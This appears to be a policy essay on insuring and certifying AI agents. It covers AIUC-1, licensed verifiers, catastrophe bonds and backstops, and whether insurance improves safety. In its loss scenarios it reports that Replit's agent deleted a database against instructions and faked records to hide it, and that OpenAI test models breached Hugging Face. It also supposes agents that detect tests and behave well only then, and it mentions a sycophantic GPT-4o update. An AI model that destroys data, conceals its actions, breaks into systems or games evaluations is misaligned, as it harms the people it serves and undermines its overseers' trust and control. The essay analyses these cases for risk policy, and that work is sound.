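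The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC a partner with a reputation to protect, but the AICPA also has an interest in the new certification because its members would earn fees from it. Whether the AICPA itself receives any of the revenue is not public.

### Licensed verification organisations

Some legislators want governments to decide who may certify AI. Under their proposals, the state would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems or developers meet them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's for "private governance". Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

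Connecticut has gone furthest. Governor Ned Lamont signed House Bill 5222 on 2 June 2026, and section 47 lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection license up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a pilot starting on 1 July 2027. The state decides which harms the IVOs should prevent, and the IVOs write the technical criteria and check AI deployments against them. Companies can choose whether to take part. If a company with a verified system is later sued, the verification counts as evidence in its favour but doesn't give it immunity. CSIS reports that the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

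The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, was introduced in the House in July 2026. According to LawAI, it would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk, and the IVOs would report to federal overseers. Virginia has so far only ordered a study. California's SB 813 would have gone further than Connecticut by shielding developers from liability if they met a private body's standards, but it failed this session.

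AIUC's founders disliked that shield. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that the companies that create a risk should be responsible for it, and that SB 813 didn't ensure this. The argument is sound, since a developer that can't be sued has less reason to care whether its certificate is deserved. AIUC also has a commercial interest in this position, because companies that aren't liable have little need for liability insurance.

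One of Zeltser's complaints about AIUC-1 is that it is a standard only on AIUC's own authority. State licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs) would fix that. A state could revoke a licence or attach conditions to it, including a ban on selling insurance to the companies an IVO verifies. CSIS describes IVOs as independent of the companies they audit, and considers AIUC's certificates and insurance a private version of the same idea.

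LawAI objects that under these frameworks developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. An IVO can have no ownership ties to a developer and still need its business. Connecticut's five IVOs would compete for clients that don't have to hire any of them, so a strict one could get no work.

In the example above, the certifier might at least have lost some commission. An IVO that sold no insurance would bear none of the losses, so only the risk of losing its licence would discourage it from passing a bad system. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for verification and the licence is worth $5 million to the IVO. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 10 percentage points.

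The threat therefore works only if the state has a good chance of spotting a lenient verifier. But the usual argument for IVOs is that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and an agency that can't judge an AI system may not be able to judge an IVO's report on one either. The agency could still have two IVOs examine the same system and ask them to explain any disagreement, or it could assign each developer a verifier. Assigning verifiers would remove most of the pressure to please clients, though developers would have to pay someone they had not chosen.

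CSIS recommends that governments license IVOs, in a paper that discloses that Fathom sponsored the research. Fathom also backed California's bill, and James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's law, built it directly on Fathom's framework. CSIS's recommendation and Connecticut's law are therefore not independent endorsements. The sponsorship doesn't show that CSIS is wrong, and its main argument, that insurers can't price AI risks they can't see, would be reasonable whoever paid for the research.

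### Compulsory liability insurance

The Institute for Law and AI instead proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have to assess the developers, and would risk their own capital on the assessment.

If an insurer charged the same doubtful applicant a $200,000 premium and expected to pay $400,000 in claims, it would expect to lose $200,000. It would therefore refuse, charge more than $400,000, or make the applicant fix its agent first. The applicant still chooses and pays the insurer, as it would an IVO, but unlike an IVO, which keeps its fee even if it is lenient, a lenient insurer loses money on the policy.

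The argument is strongest when the insurer does its own assessment, as Munich Re does for aiSure. If the insurer leaves the assessment to an MGA, the conflict of interest returns, since the MGA may earn commission on a policy that will lose its carrier money. Much of the current market works this way. Of the companies in the table, only Munich Re is known to put up its own capital and assess the AI itself. A law that required insurance could also require anyone who assesses a developer for a carrier to bear a minimum share of the losses. The 20% in the example gives some idea of how large that share might need to be, though the right figure would depend on fees and commissions.

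An insurer also cares only about losses that it would have to pay. Suppose a developer's system has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and the law requires $50 million of cover. The expected damage is $10 million, but the insurer's expected payment is only $500,000, or 5% of the damage. The insurer could assess its own risk honestly and still give little attention to the other 95%. A higher required limit would bring the insurer's expected payment closer to the expected damage, if anyone would sell the cover.

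The limited supply of insurance may be the largest practical obstacle to requiring AI developers to carry it. Specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million, and CSIS says OpenAI has reportedly been unable to get more than about $300 million in total. If the law required more than the market offered, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to provide the cover itself. Connecticut's pilot avoids this problem because an independent verification organisation (IVO) needs expertise and a licence, but not hundreds of millions of dollars.

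The law could also combine compulsory insurance with licensed verifiers by requiring developers to buy insurance and letting each insurer choose and pay an IVO to examine the system. The IVO would then work for the insurer, which loses money if the report is too generous. This is close to the history Dattani described, in which insurers funded the people who did the checking. The developer would still bear the cost through its premium, but it could no longer dismiss a verifier for being strict. It could only look for another insurer, which would have the same reason to want an accurate report.

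## Whether the cover reaches misuse, misaligned behaviour and catastrophe

AIUC-1 and the policies sold alongside it don't cover the same dangers. The standard has requirements on cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, but published descriptions of AIUC's insurance don't appear to mention either. Conversely, a liability policy may pay for harm from behaviour that no test would have caught.

### What AIUC-1 asks about misuse

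A vendor can meet both requirements in AIUC-1's society domain, F001 on cyberattacks and exploitation and F002 on catastrophic misuse, with test results from the developer of the underlying model. The January 2026 version may have been stricter. *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, LatticeFlow AI's summary of that version, says vendors must have guardrails "implemented and documented", while the July text has "or". But LatticeFlow paraphrases the standard, so AIUC may not have relaxed the rule.

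Relying on the model developer's tests is partly reasonable, because a company that sells a refund chatbot has no laboratory to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But the vendor adds its own instructions, data and tools, and a coding agent that can run programs is more useful to a hacker than the model alone. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing only the underlying model can't establish whether the finished system is properly controlled, yet its society requirements allow vendors to rely on such an assessment.

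Other parts of AIUC-1 fill some of the gap. E010 requires an acceptable-use policy that prohibits activities such as jailbreaking and generating harmful content, and tools to detect violations. Blocking violations in real time is optional. The quarterly outside tests include jailbreaking, but testers must try to misuse an agent for a cyberattack only if the vendor included that risk in its risk taxonomy.

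AIUC-1 has no domain for misaligned behaviour. The closest requirements limit what an agent can do, whatever its reasons. This is sensible because a $100 cap on refunds restricts a confused agent and a scheming one equally, but the approach works only for actions that the vendor thought to limit.

### A support agent invents a refund policy

The full wordings of current AI policies are not public, so the conclusions about payment in this and the next four cases are inferred from published descriptions and from how such policies usually work. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, expects several complementary kinds of cover to develop around AI agents instead of a single policy, in which case a loss could fall outside all of them.

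Suppose a shop's AI support agent wrongly tells 5,000 customers that they can return sale items, and each customer loses $40. AIUC-1 requires a test for hallucinations every quarter. If the customers sue, the claim seems to fit AIUC's, Armilla's and Testudo's descriptions of their liability cover. Munich Re's aiSure would pay only if the mistakes broke an agreed performance guarantee. Nobody committed a crime, and the $200,000 total is far below any of the coverage limits.

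The shop might still recover nothing. If its policy has a $10,000 deductible per claim and the insurer treats the 5,000 complaints as separate claims, each falls below the deductible. If the insurer treats them as one claim, it pays $190,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that policies state in advance whether similar hallucinations with a common cause count as a single loss. Insurers and policyholders have fought over such wording before, when billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

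The same report recommends that carriers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. An exclusion this broad would remove cover for the loss that AI insurers use to advertise their products. To apply it fairly, a claims adjuster might put the customer's question to the underlying model on its own, then check the documents the agent had retrieved and the instructions the shop had given it. But a wrong answer from the model on its own would prove little, because it would not have the shop's returns policy. The report concedes that few claims will be large enough to justify such an investigation, which would cost a quarter of the sum in dispute here if its price were $50,000.

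### An agent exceeds its permissions and deletes data

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The paper classes this as an alignment failure and Air Canada's chatbot error as a reliability failure.

AIUC-1 is fairly strong here, because its tool-call tests check whether an agent can be made to take unauthorised actions. If an agent deletes data, whether insurance pays depends on whose data it was. If a vendor's agent destroys a customer's database and the customer sues, Armilla's policy seems to cover the claim, since Armilla says it covers agent mistakes and misuse of tools. The vendor's contract may limit what the vendor owes, and Armilla's policy pays at most $5 million per model.

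If a company's AI agent deletes the company's own data, there may be no third party with a claim, in which case a liability policy pays nothing. A cyber policy might pay to restore the data, but some require a security breach, and deletion by an agent with a valid password may not count as one. General liability insurance is also unlikely to help, since the standard American form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property.

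Exclusions for deliberate acts would probably not apply, because they normally concern what the policyholder or its staff intended, and the company had told the agent to change nothing. A carrier could try to argue that the agent acted deliberately, especially if the policy excludes "intentional acts" without specifying whose. The faked records might cause more trouble, because they could delay discovery of the loss and mislead the adjuster. Tamper-evident logs would help, but AIUC-1 makes them optional.

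### A criminal uses a voice agent for fraud

Suppose a criminal rents a voice agent, has it pose as a bank, and persuades 300 people to transfer $5,000 each. The agent has done what its user wanted. The vendor's acceptable-use policy should prohibit this, but F001 may not cover telephone fraud, and the vendor may not have listed it as a risk for outsiders to test.

The victims' best hope is probably their bank or any crime insurance they hold. They could also sue the vendor for failing to vet its customer or notice the calls. Testudo insures deployers against claims over AI-generated outputs, and a vendor with similar policy wording might be covered. Armilla's cover would be harder to use if it still requires the AI to underperform, because the agent performed well and only the safeguards around it failed.

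An exclusion for criminal acts usually stops criminals from insuring their own crimes, so an innocent vendor might keep its cover. An exclusion for misuse by anyone would be much worse for the vendor. Armilla's 2024 warranty excluded adversarial attacks and use outside the agreed purpose, and a liability policy with the same exclusions would probably pay nothing if a criminal misused the vendor's system.

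*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse. One reason is third-party moral hazard, in which insurance changes the behaviour of outsiders. For example, a ransomware gang may demand more from a victim it knows is insured. Criminals also look for the weakest platform, so a vendor's low fraud rate last year may be a poor predictor of next year's if a competitor tightens its checks.

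### A model behaves well in tests and disobeys in use

Suppose 1,000 agents apply for certification. Of these, 790 are sound, 200 have faults that the tests reveal, and 10 can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The 200 faulty agents fail, but all 10 deceptive agents pass, and their share rises from 1% of applicants to 1.25% of certificate holders. Certified agents are much safer on average than applicants, but certification hasn't removed any of the deceptive ones, and running ten times as many similar tests wouldn't either.

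An insurer would learn more from watching the agent at work. AIUC-1 makes monitoring across risk categories optional, though it requires logs. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board against treating a model's displayed reasoning as proof of why it acted, because that reasoning may not match the steps it took. It recommended recording inputs, tool calls, approvals and consequences instead, which is particularly good advice for an agent that may be hiding something.

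Insurance may deal with misaligned behaviour better than testing does. Cover under a liability policy generally doesn't depend on why the software went wrong, so an agent's deliberate leak of customer records would be treated like an accidental one. Armilla's original trigger for a payout was performance worse than initially expected, which fits an agent that did better in its assessment than in use. Under an aiSure policy, errors would count the same whatever their cause.

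The published descriptions of the new AI policies don't mention misaligned behaviour, so any cover for it seems to be silent, meaning neither expressly included nor excluded. A carrier might refuse to pay if the policyholder had seen the agent ignore instructions and hadn't disclosed it. Carriers could also add an exclusion once they notice the exposure, as they did with generative AI.

### A frontier model helps with a mass-casualty attack

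Suppose a terrorist group uses one of the most capable models to make a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. F002 addresses this danger, but AIUC-1 applies to vendors of products built on such models. It has no controls for the companies that supply the models, according to the comparison of standards in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

The families would probably sue the model's developer. They would typically have to prove that the developer was negligent and that the model's help made a difference to an attack the terrorists carried out. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, for a subset of AI harms. If that subset included this attack, the families would still have to prove causation.

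The developer's insurance might not pay even if the families won. Business policies often exclude or restrict cover for terrorism, war, and biological or nuclear harm, and there is no sign that the specialist AI policies cover these harms more fully. The limit would also be far too low. A $50 million payment would come to $10,000 for each person killed, before legal fees. It would cover almost none of the losses from a pandemic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion.

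### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If nobody directed the models at Hugging Face, this was misaligned behaviour rather than misuse, because the models used methods their developer didn't intend.

Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's insurance policies are public. If Hugging Face has cyber insurance, that would be the most natural policy to pay, since such policies typically cover investigating a breach and restoring systems. The insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

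It is less clear which of OpenAI's policies would pay. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder's own systems, though it may include some liability to others. Technology E&O insurance may not apply because an internal test is arguably neither a product nor a service. Insurance tied to an AIUC-1 certificate or an Armilla assessment would normally apply to a product in use, but OpenAI was still testing these models. A developer could therefore hold several policies, none of which clearly covers a break-in caused by its own test.

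The wording may also assume a human intruder, for example if Hugging Face's policy covers "unauthorised access by any person or user". An insurer could hardly refuse every claim in which software broke in, because that would exclude ordinary computer viruses. But a person usually releases a virus to cause harm, whereas here people at OpenAI started a test and the models carried out the break-in. A court might treat the models as OpenAI's tools and OpenAI as the "person", which would probably preserve Hugging Face's cover.

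For OpenAI, the harder question is whose intentions count. If the models were only tools, OpenAI didn't intend the breach, although an insurer could ask whether it should have expected one given how it ran the test. If the models were more like rogue employees, OpenAI might benefit from wording that protects a company when an employee secretly breaks the law, but a definition of "employee" written for people is unlikely to include a model.

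AIUC has proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board that avoids most of this. It would treat an event as an AI incident if the "development, provision, or use" of AI causes or materially contributes to harms such as data compromise or unauthorised action. Testing is part of development, and the definition doesn't require a human user. AIUC suggested it for incident reporting, but an insurer could adapt it. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would presumably be plenty for one company's clean-up costs, so in a case like this the policy's wording probably matters more than its limit.

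### One fault, thousands of claims

The limit matters much more when many policyholders have losses at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. CSIS warns that a single model failure could cause thousands of losses at unrelated companies, and compares the risk to terrorism or a pandemic.

A hypothetical example shows why this keeps limits low. An insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in a year less than once every 500 years on average.

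Suppose that 300 of the policyholders use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs all 300 the full $10 million. This adds only $30 million to the expected annual cost, or $30,000 per policy. But in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $3 billion. If it sets aside another $2.8 billion to cover this, and its investors want a 10% return on that money, each policyholder has to pay an extra $280,000 a year, which is more than twice the expected claims.

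An insurer that could afford to lose only $500 million to one fault would have to cut the limit to about $1.7 million per policyholder if the fault could cause full losses at all 300. If it thought a fault would cause full losses at only 30 of them, it could offer almost $17 million. The limit therefore depends heavily on how many policyholders would suffer full losses from one fault. Nobody can yet estimate that well, so caution is understandable.

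The alternative is to exclude the shared fault and keep a higher limit for everything else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says insurers currently use both methods, capping cover in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding large outages at model providers. It calls these methods "blunt (but effective)". It suggests that cover for large companies could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data and learn to model correlated losses.

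Some features of the market make a simultaneous failure less likely. Developers offer several families of models, and most companies that build on them keep a backup from another developer. A backup is very useful in an outage, but less useful when a model gives plausible wrong answers, because someone has to notice the errors before switching. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and took about a week to withdraw it.

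Losses can also be correlated without a fault in any model. One court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for things their chatbots already do, and a backup model would not help. A new model that is very good at finding software flaws could make every policyholder easier to attack. Shared testing is another risk. AIUC warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed a fault in one agent, they might well miss it in all the others.

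### What frontier developers can buy

The developers of the most capable models can buy more insurance than their customers, but still not much for their size.

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Testudo's limit | $9.25 million |
| Armilla's limit per organisation | $25 million, with $5 million per model |
| AIUC's reported maximum | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | About $300 million |
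| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |

According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay its settlement from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future ones. OpenAI's reported cover would have paid a fifth of that settlement, assuming the policies covered copyright at all.

A developer that pays its own losses has a reason to avoid them, so the shortage of insurance isn't entirely bad for safety. But the developer doesn't pay for all the losses its model causes. Suppose a fault in the model cost 2,000 deployers $1 million each, or $2 billion in total. If their contracts capped the developer's liability at an average of $50,000 per customer, it would owe at most $100 million, well within OpenAI's reported cover. The deployers would bear the other $1.9 billion or claim on their own policies, which might exclude failures of the underlying model.

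Those caps don't bind people who never signed a contract with the developer, such as the victims of an attack. Their claims could exceed both the developer's insurance and its assets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private insurance markets could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. OpenAI's reported difficulty in buying more than $300 million of cover suggests that insurers have the money but aren't willing to risk it on a developer whose worst case they can't estimate.

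### A mutual owned by developers

One proposal is for frontier developers to insure each other through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of nuclear power companies, as a model. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* instead uses the Protection and Indemnity Clubs, through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855.

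Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to check that the others are careful. They also have expertise that an ordinary insurer lacks. The mutual could fund safety research that no single developer wants to pay for alone, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests it could be independent enough to act as a real check on its members.

There are very few frontier AI developers to share the cost of a catastrophe. The American nuclear industry covers about $13 billion of damage from a reactor accident, above what ordinary insurers pay, or roughly $140 million for each of its more than 90 reactors. Five AI developers splitting the same sum would owe $2.6 billion each, perhaps just after a catastrophe, when their share prices had collapsed and their customers had left. They also compete fiercely, and might not let each other's inspectors examine an unreleased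 model.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money to cover a disaster before it happens. Investors pay into a separate legal entity, which holds their money in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

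AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates what this would cost for AI. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, another 8% to 12%, because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article describes this as a minimum and projects that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

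The initial sum is not much more than OpenAI reportedly has already, and five companies would share it. The 2% is also a guess. If the true chance of losing everything were 15% a year, investors would lose money on average even at a return of 14%. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that investors would know far less than the developers, and that somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk.

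Choosing what triggers the bond's payout is also difficult. A court judgment is accurate but can take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the harm. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over whose model was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two options, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

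AI Frontiers also proposes that developers with better safety ratings pay less. Paying 10% instead of 14% on a $100 million share of the bond would save a developer $4 million a year. According to AI Frontiers, frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A saving of that size would therefore probably not change much, though the rating would matter more with a larger bond.

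### A government backstop

For the largest losses, both CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggest a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above a certain amount. Their precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI and introduce it in stages.

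A backstop limits how much private insurers can lose, so they may be willing to sell more cover below that limit. It could also prevent a panic like the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew cover for terrorism. That withdrawal halted large construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in.

The main objection to a government backstop is moral hazard, because a developer that knows the government will pay has less reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion a year to reduce the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. The expected benefit to society is $2 billion a year, so the money is worth spending. But a developer with only $100 billion to lose would expect to save just $200 million a year. If the government covered losses above $13.5 billion, that saving would fall to $27 million. The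 objection is therefore correct, but even without a backstop the developer would have too little reason to spend the money.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that governments already provide an implicit backstop because they can't credibly promise to abandon the public after a disaster. An explicit backstop would at least let them ask for something in return. It notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, whereas the terrorism backstop created after 2001 was simply a subsidy, and there is evidence that it caused moral hazard.

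The government could in theory charge the developer a premium equal to the expected cost of its promise. In the example, that premium would be almost $10 billion a year and would fall by about $2 billion if the developer took the precaution, which would give it good reason to spend the $1 billion. But nobody can currently distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 0.8% chance, so the discount would be largely guesswork. The government could more practically make the backstop conditional on specific precautions, such as strong security for the model and outside tests of whether it can help make weapons. It would still have to judge which precautions work, but it wouldn't need to set an exact discount for each one.

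## Whether insurers' requirements make AI safer

Supporters of AI insurance argue that it can prevent harm as well as pay for it. In their view, tests would reveal which systems are risky, and insurers would charge more to cover those systems or refuse to cover them. Buyers would then improve their systems to get better terms, and losses would fall.

### Four steps and the evidence for each

The deployer in the earlier example, whose chatbot fails in 0.5% of a million conversations a year, has an expected annual loss of $100,000. Better checks would cost $50,000 a year and cut the failure rate to 0.1%, reducing the expected loss to $20,000. If the deployer paid its own losses, it would buy the checks, because they would reduce those losses by $80,000. If it had full cover at a flat premium of $60,000, it would not, because the whole saving would go to its insurer. If the insurer instead tested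 the chatbot and set the premium at the expected loss, the checks would lower the premium from $100,000 to $20,000, and the deployer would again have reason to buy them.

In this example, accurate pricing only undoes the moral hazard that insurance created. To make the chatbot safer than it would have been without insurance, the insurer has to do something more, such as discovering through its test that the deployer had badly underestimated the failure rate.

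Each step needs its own evidence, and the firms that sell AI insurance have published little of it.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal risk | Systems with worse scores later fail more often | Numbers of tests, such as ElevenLabs' 5,835, and KPMG's statement that testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities |
| Prices or refusals reflect the results | Premiums for better and worse scores, and the share of applicants refused | General statements from AIUC and Munich Re that results affect terms |
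| Buyers improve | Failure rates before and after repairs, compared with similar systems whose owners sought no cover | AIUC's account that vendors fix faults before the final audit, without figures |
| Losses fall | Claims per use for insured systems and for similar uninsured ones | No figures |

AIUC could provide much of this information now. If it published the share of attacks that succeed in the first round of testing and in the retest, outsiders could see how much vendors fix between the two.

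Evidence on losses will take longer, because claims are still scarce. The cyber insurer Resilience traced none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection or the misuse of agents, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026). In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, which Rosanes cites, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI. The two findings are compatible, because losses linked to AI are a much broader category than losses from attacks specific to AI.

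Even a clear fall in claims might not show that insurers' requirements made AI safer, because AI seems to be getting safer per use anyway. AIUC estimates in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that recorded incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5 times a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, before any publicised policy based on AIUC-1 existed. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But if the trend is roughly right, an insurer whose clients' failure rate halved in a year would have done no better than average.

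### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test, because insurers faced another fast-changing technology and asked their clients to adopt safeguards. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to grow the market. The hope was that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, then charge companies that adopted them lower premiums. Insurers also renew policies every year, so they could adapt faster than legislators.

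Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurers mostly didn't improve security. They summarise the study in two articles from the same year, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They follow the cyber insurance market from California's 2002 law on reporting data breaches, identify what stopped insurers, and ask whether the same obstacles exist in AI.

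Cyber insurers lacked data because companies had to report breaches of personal information but few other attacks. Criminals also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers also struggled to tell good security from bad. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company could answer every question truthfully and still be easy to attack. For example, it might use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but forget to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. More thorough assessments were available, but Schwarcz and Wolff write that many insurers avoided them for fear of upsetting clients.

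CSIS also reports the study's finding that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and were enforced inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Paying a $500,000 ransom may be the cheapest way to settle one claim, but it gives criminals a reason to attack someone else, who may have a different insurer or none.

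AIUC's technical tests avoid the weakness of questionnaires, but AIUC still faces pressure from competitors. An AIUC-1 certificate takes at least four weeks, whereas Armilla has told start-ups that they can have cover within 24 hours. Most other AI insurers don't appear to test at all. A vendor in a hurry to sell may choose the insurer that requires the least, as Schwarcz and Wolff would expect.

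### The case that cyber insurers improved

Trout, who works at AIUC, replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome these problems. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, and they have agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

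The timing weakens this defence, because insurers seem to have become stricter largely after losing money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that earlier pressure from reinsurers and industry bodies might have let insurers spread such controls sooner and lessen the ransomware surge.

Trout also argues that crude pricing can still reduce harm, because a premium that rises with a company's size or use of AI discourages excessive use. In the chatbot example, a flat premium of $60,000 for a million conversations comes to 6 cents each. If the premium rose with use, the deployer would stop using the chatbot where it was worth less than 6 cents a conversation. That would prevent some failures, but it would give the deployer no reason to buy the better checks.

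Neither side bases its case on a measurement of how much insurers' requirements reduced cyber losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurance pays only 28% of the loss in the average breach at an insured business, and covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the whole economy. A company that bears the other 72% still has good reason to prevent breaches, so moral hazard may have done limited damage. But the insurer will undervalue prevention because it pays only 28% of the loss.

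A good measurement would have to separate the effect of a security control on claims from the effect of an insurer's requirement on whether clients adopt that control. Suppose 1% of companies with multi-factor authentication make a claim each year, compared with 3% of companies without it. Some of the difference may exist because careful companies also update their software sooner. Even if authentication explains all of it, most clients might have adopted it without the requirement. If 700 of an insurer's 1,000 clients would have used it anyway and the requirement leads the other 300 to adopt it, the requirement prevents six claims a year, reducing the total from 16 to 10. To estimate this effect, researchers could compare claims from similar companies at two insurers, before and after only one of the insurers introduced the requirement. The same design would work for AIUC-1.

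### Anaesthetists and carmakers

The optimists' strongest precedent is in medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong, and developed safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

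*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports these figures and says the claims project and other efforts by mutual insurers are widely seen as a major cause. Anaesthetic drugs and monitors also improved over those decades, so the insurers' efforts can't be the only cause. But the case includes every step of the argument, from evidence about risk to lower premiums, changed behaviour and fewer deaths.

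AI agents are a harder case than anaesthesia. Anaesthetists do much the same job in every hospital, the worst injuries are usually obvious, and a good practice stays useful for years. Agents do thousands of different jobs, and many of their errors go unnoticed. Anaesthetists also had a strong reason besides money to keep their patients alive, while the financial reward for AI deployers might be too small. A 25% discount on the chatbot deployer's $100,000 premium would save it $25,000, half the cost of the better checks.

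American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. Published ratings encourage safer design even if premiums barely respond, because buyers can compare cars. With AIUC-1, buyers can see only that a vendor passed, so a certified vendor gains little public credit for becoming safer.

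### Trout's conditions

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) proposes a two-step explanation of why insurance reduces harm in some cases but not in others. Trout gives an AIUC address but says that AIUC did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

The first step is to ask whether companies were already taking too little care before they bought insurance. If they were taking the right amount, insurance can only make things worse or leave them unchanged. Trout lists several reasons why they might take too little:

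- They could not pay for all the harm they might cause.
- Competition punishes them for spending on safety.
- Customers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones.
- Each company hopes that others will protect the industry's reputation.
- They expect a government rescue.
- Their managers are overconfident.

Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause are called judgment-proof. For example, a start-up with $2 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage has an expected loss of only $20,000, because it can't lose more than it has. A safeguard that costs $100,000 and halves the risk would save the start-up just $10,000. It would save an insurer with a $50 million limit $250,000, so the insurer would have good reason to require it. But the policy would cost at least $250,000 even with the safeguard, so the start-up would buy it only if its customers or the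 law required it.

According to Trout, whether insurers make their clients more careful depends on the type of policyholder, risk, and insurer, and on the structure of the market. An insurer is better at this when it can observe its clients, understands the risk, and won't lose clients to a more lenient competitor.

Trout expects the least benefit for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own customers, because companies already lose business when their products fail. Most of the failures AIUC and Armilla use as examples are of this kind. A hotel whose voice agent misquotes its cancellation terms can switch to another supplier. The main remaining problem is that the hotel can't judge the agent before buying it, and a test result can help with that, with or without an insurance policy. Kvist's account of the customer support company Ada, whose test results helped persuade a buyer,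 is consistent with this.

The second step isn't very encouraging for AI agents either. Their behaviour changes whenever a vendor updates the model, and several insurers compete for the same vendors. Insurance could still do some good among young vendors with few assets, particularly when large customers demand high coverage limits. AIUC's hands-on help for a company with two or three employees may be an example, though AIUC could have sold that help without an insurance policy.

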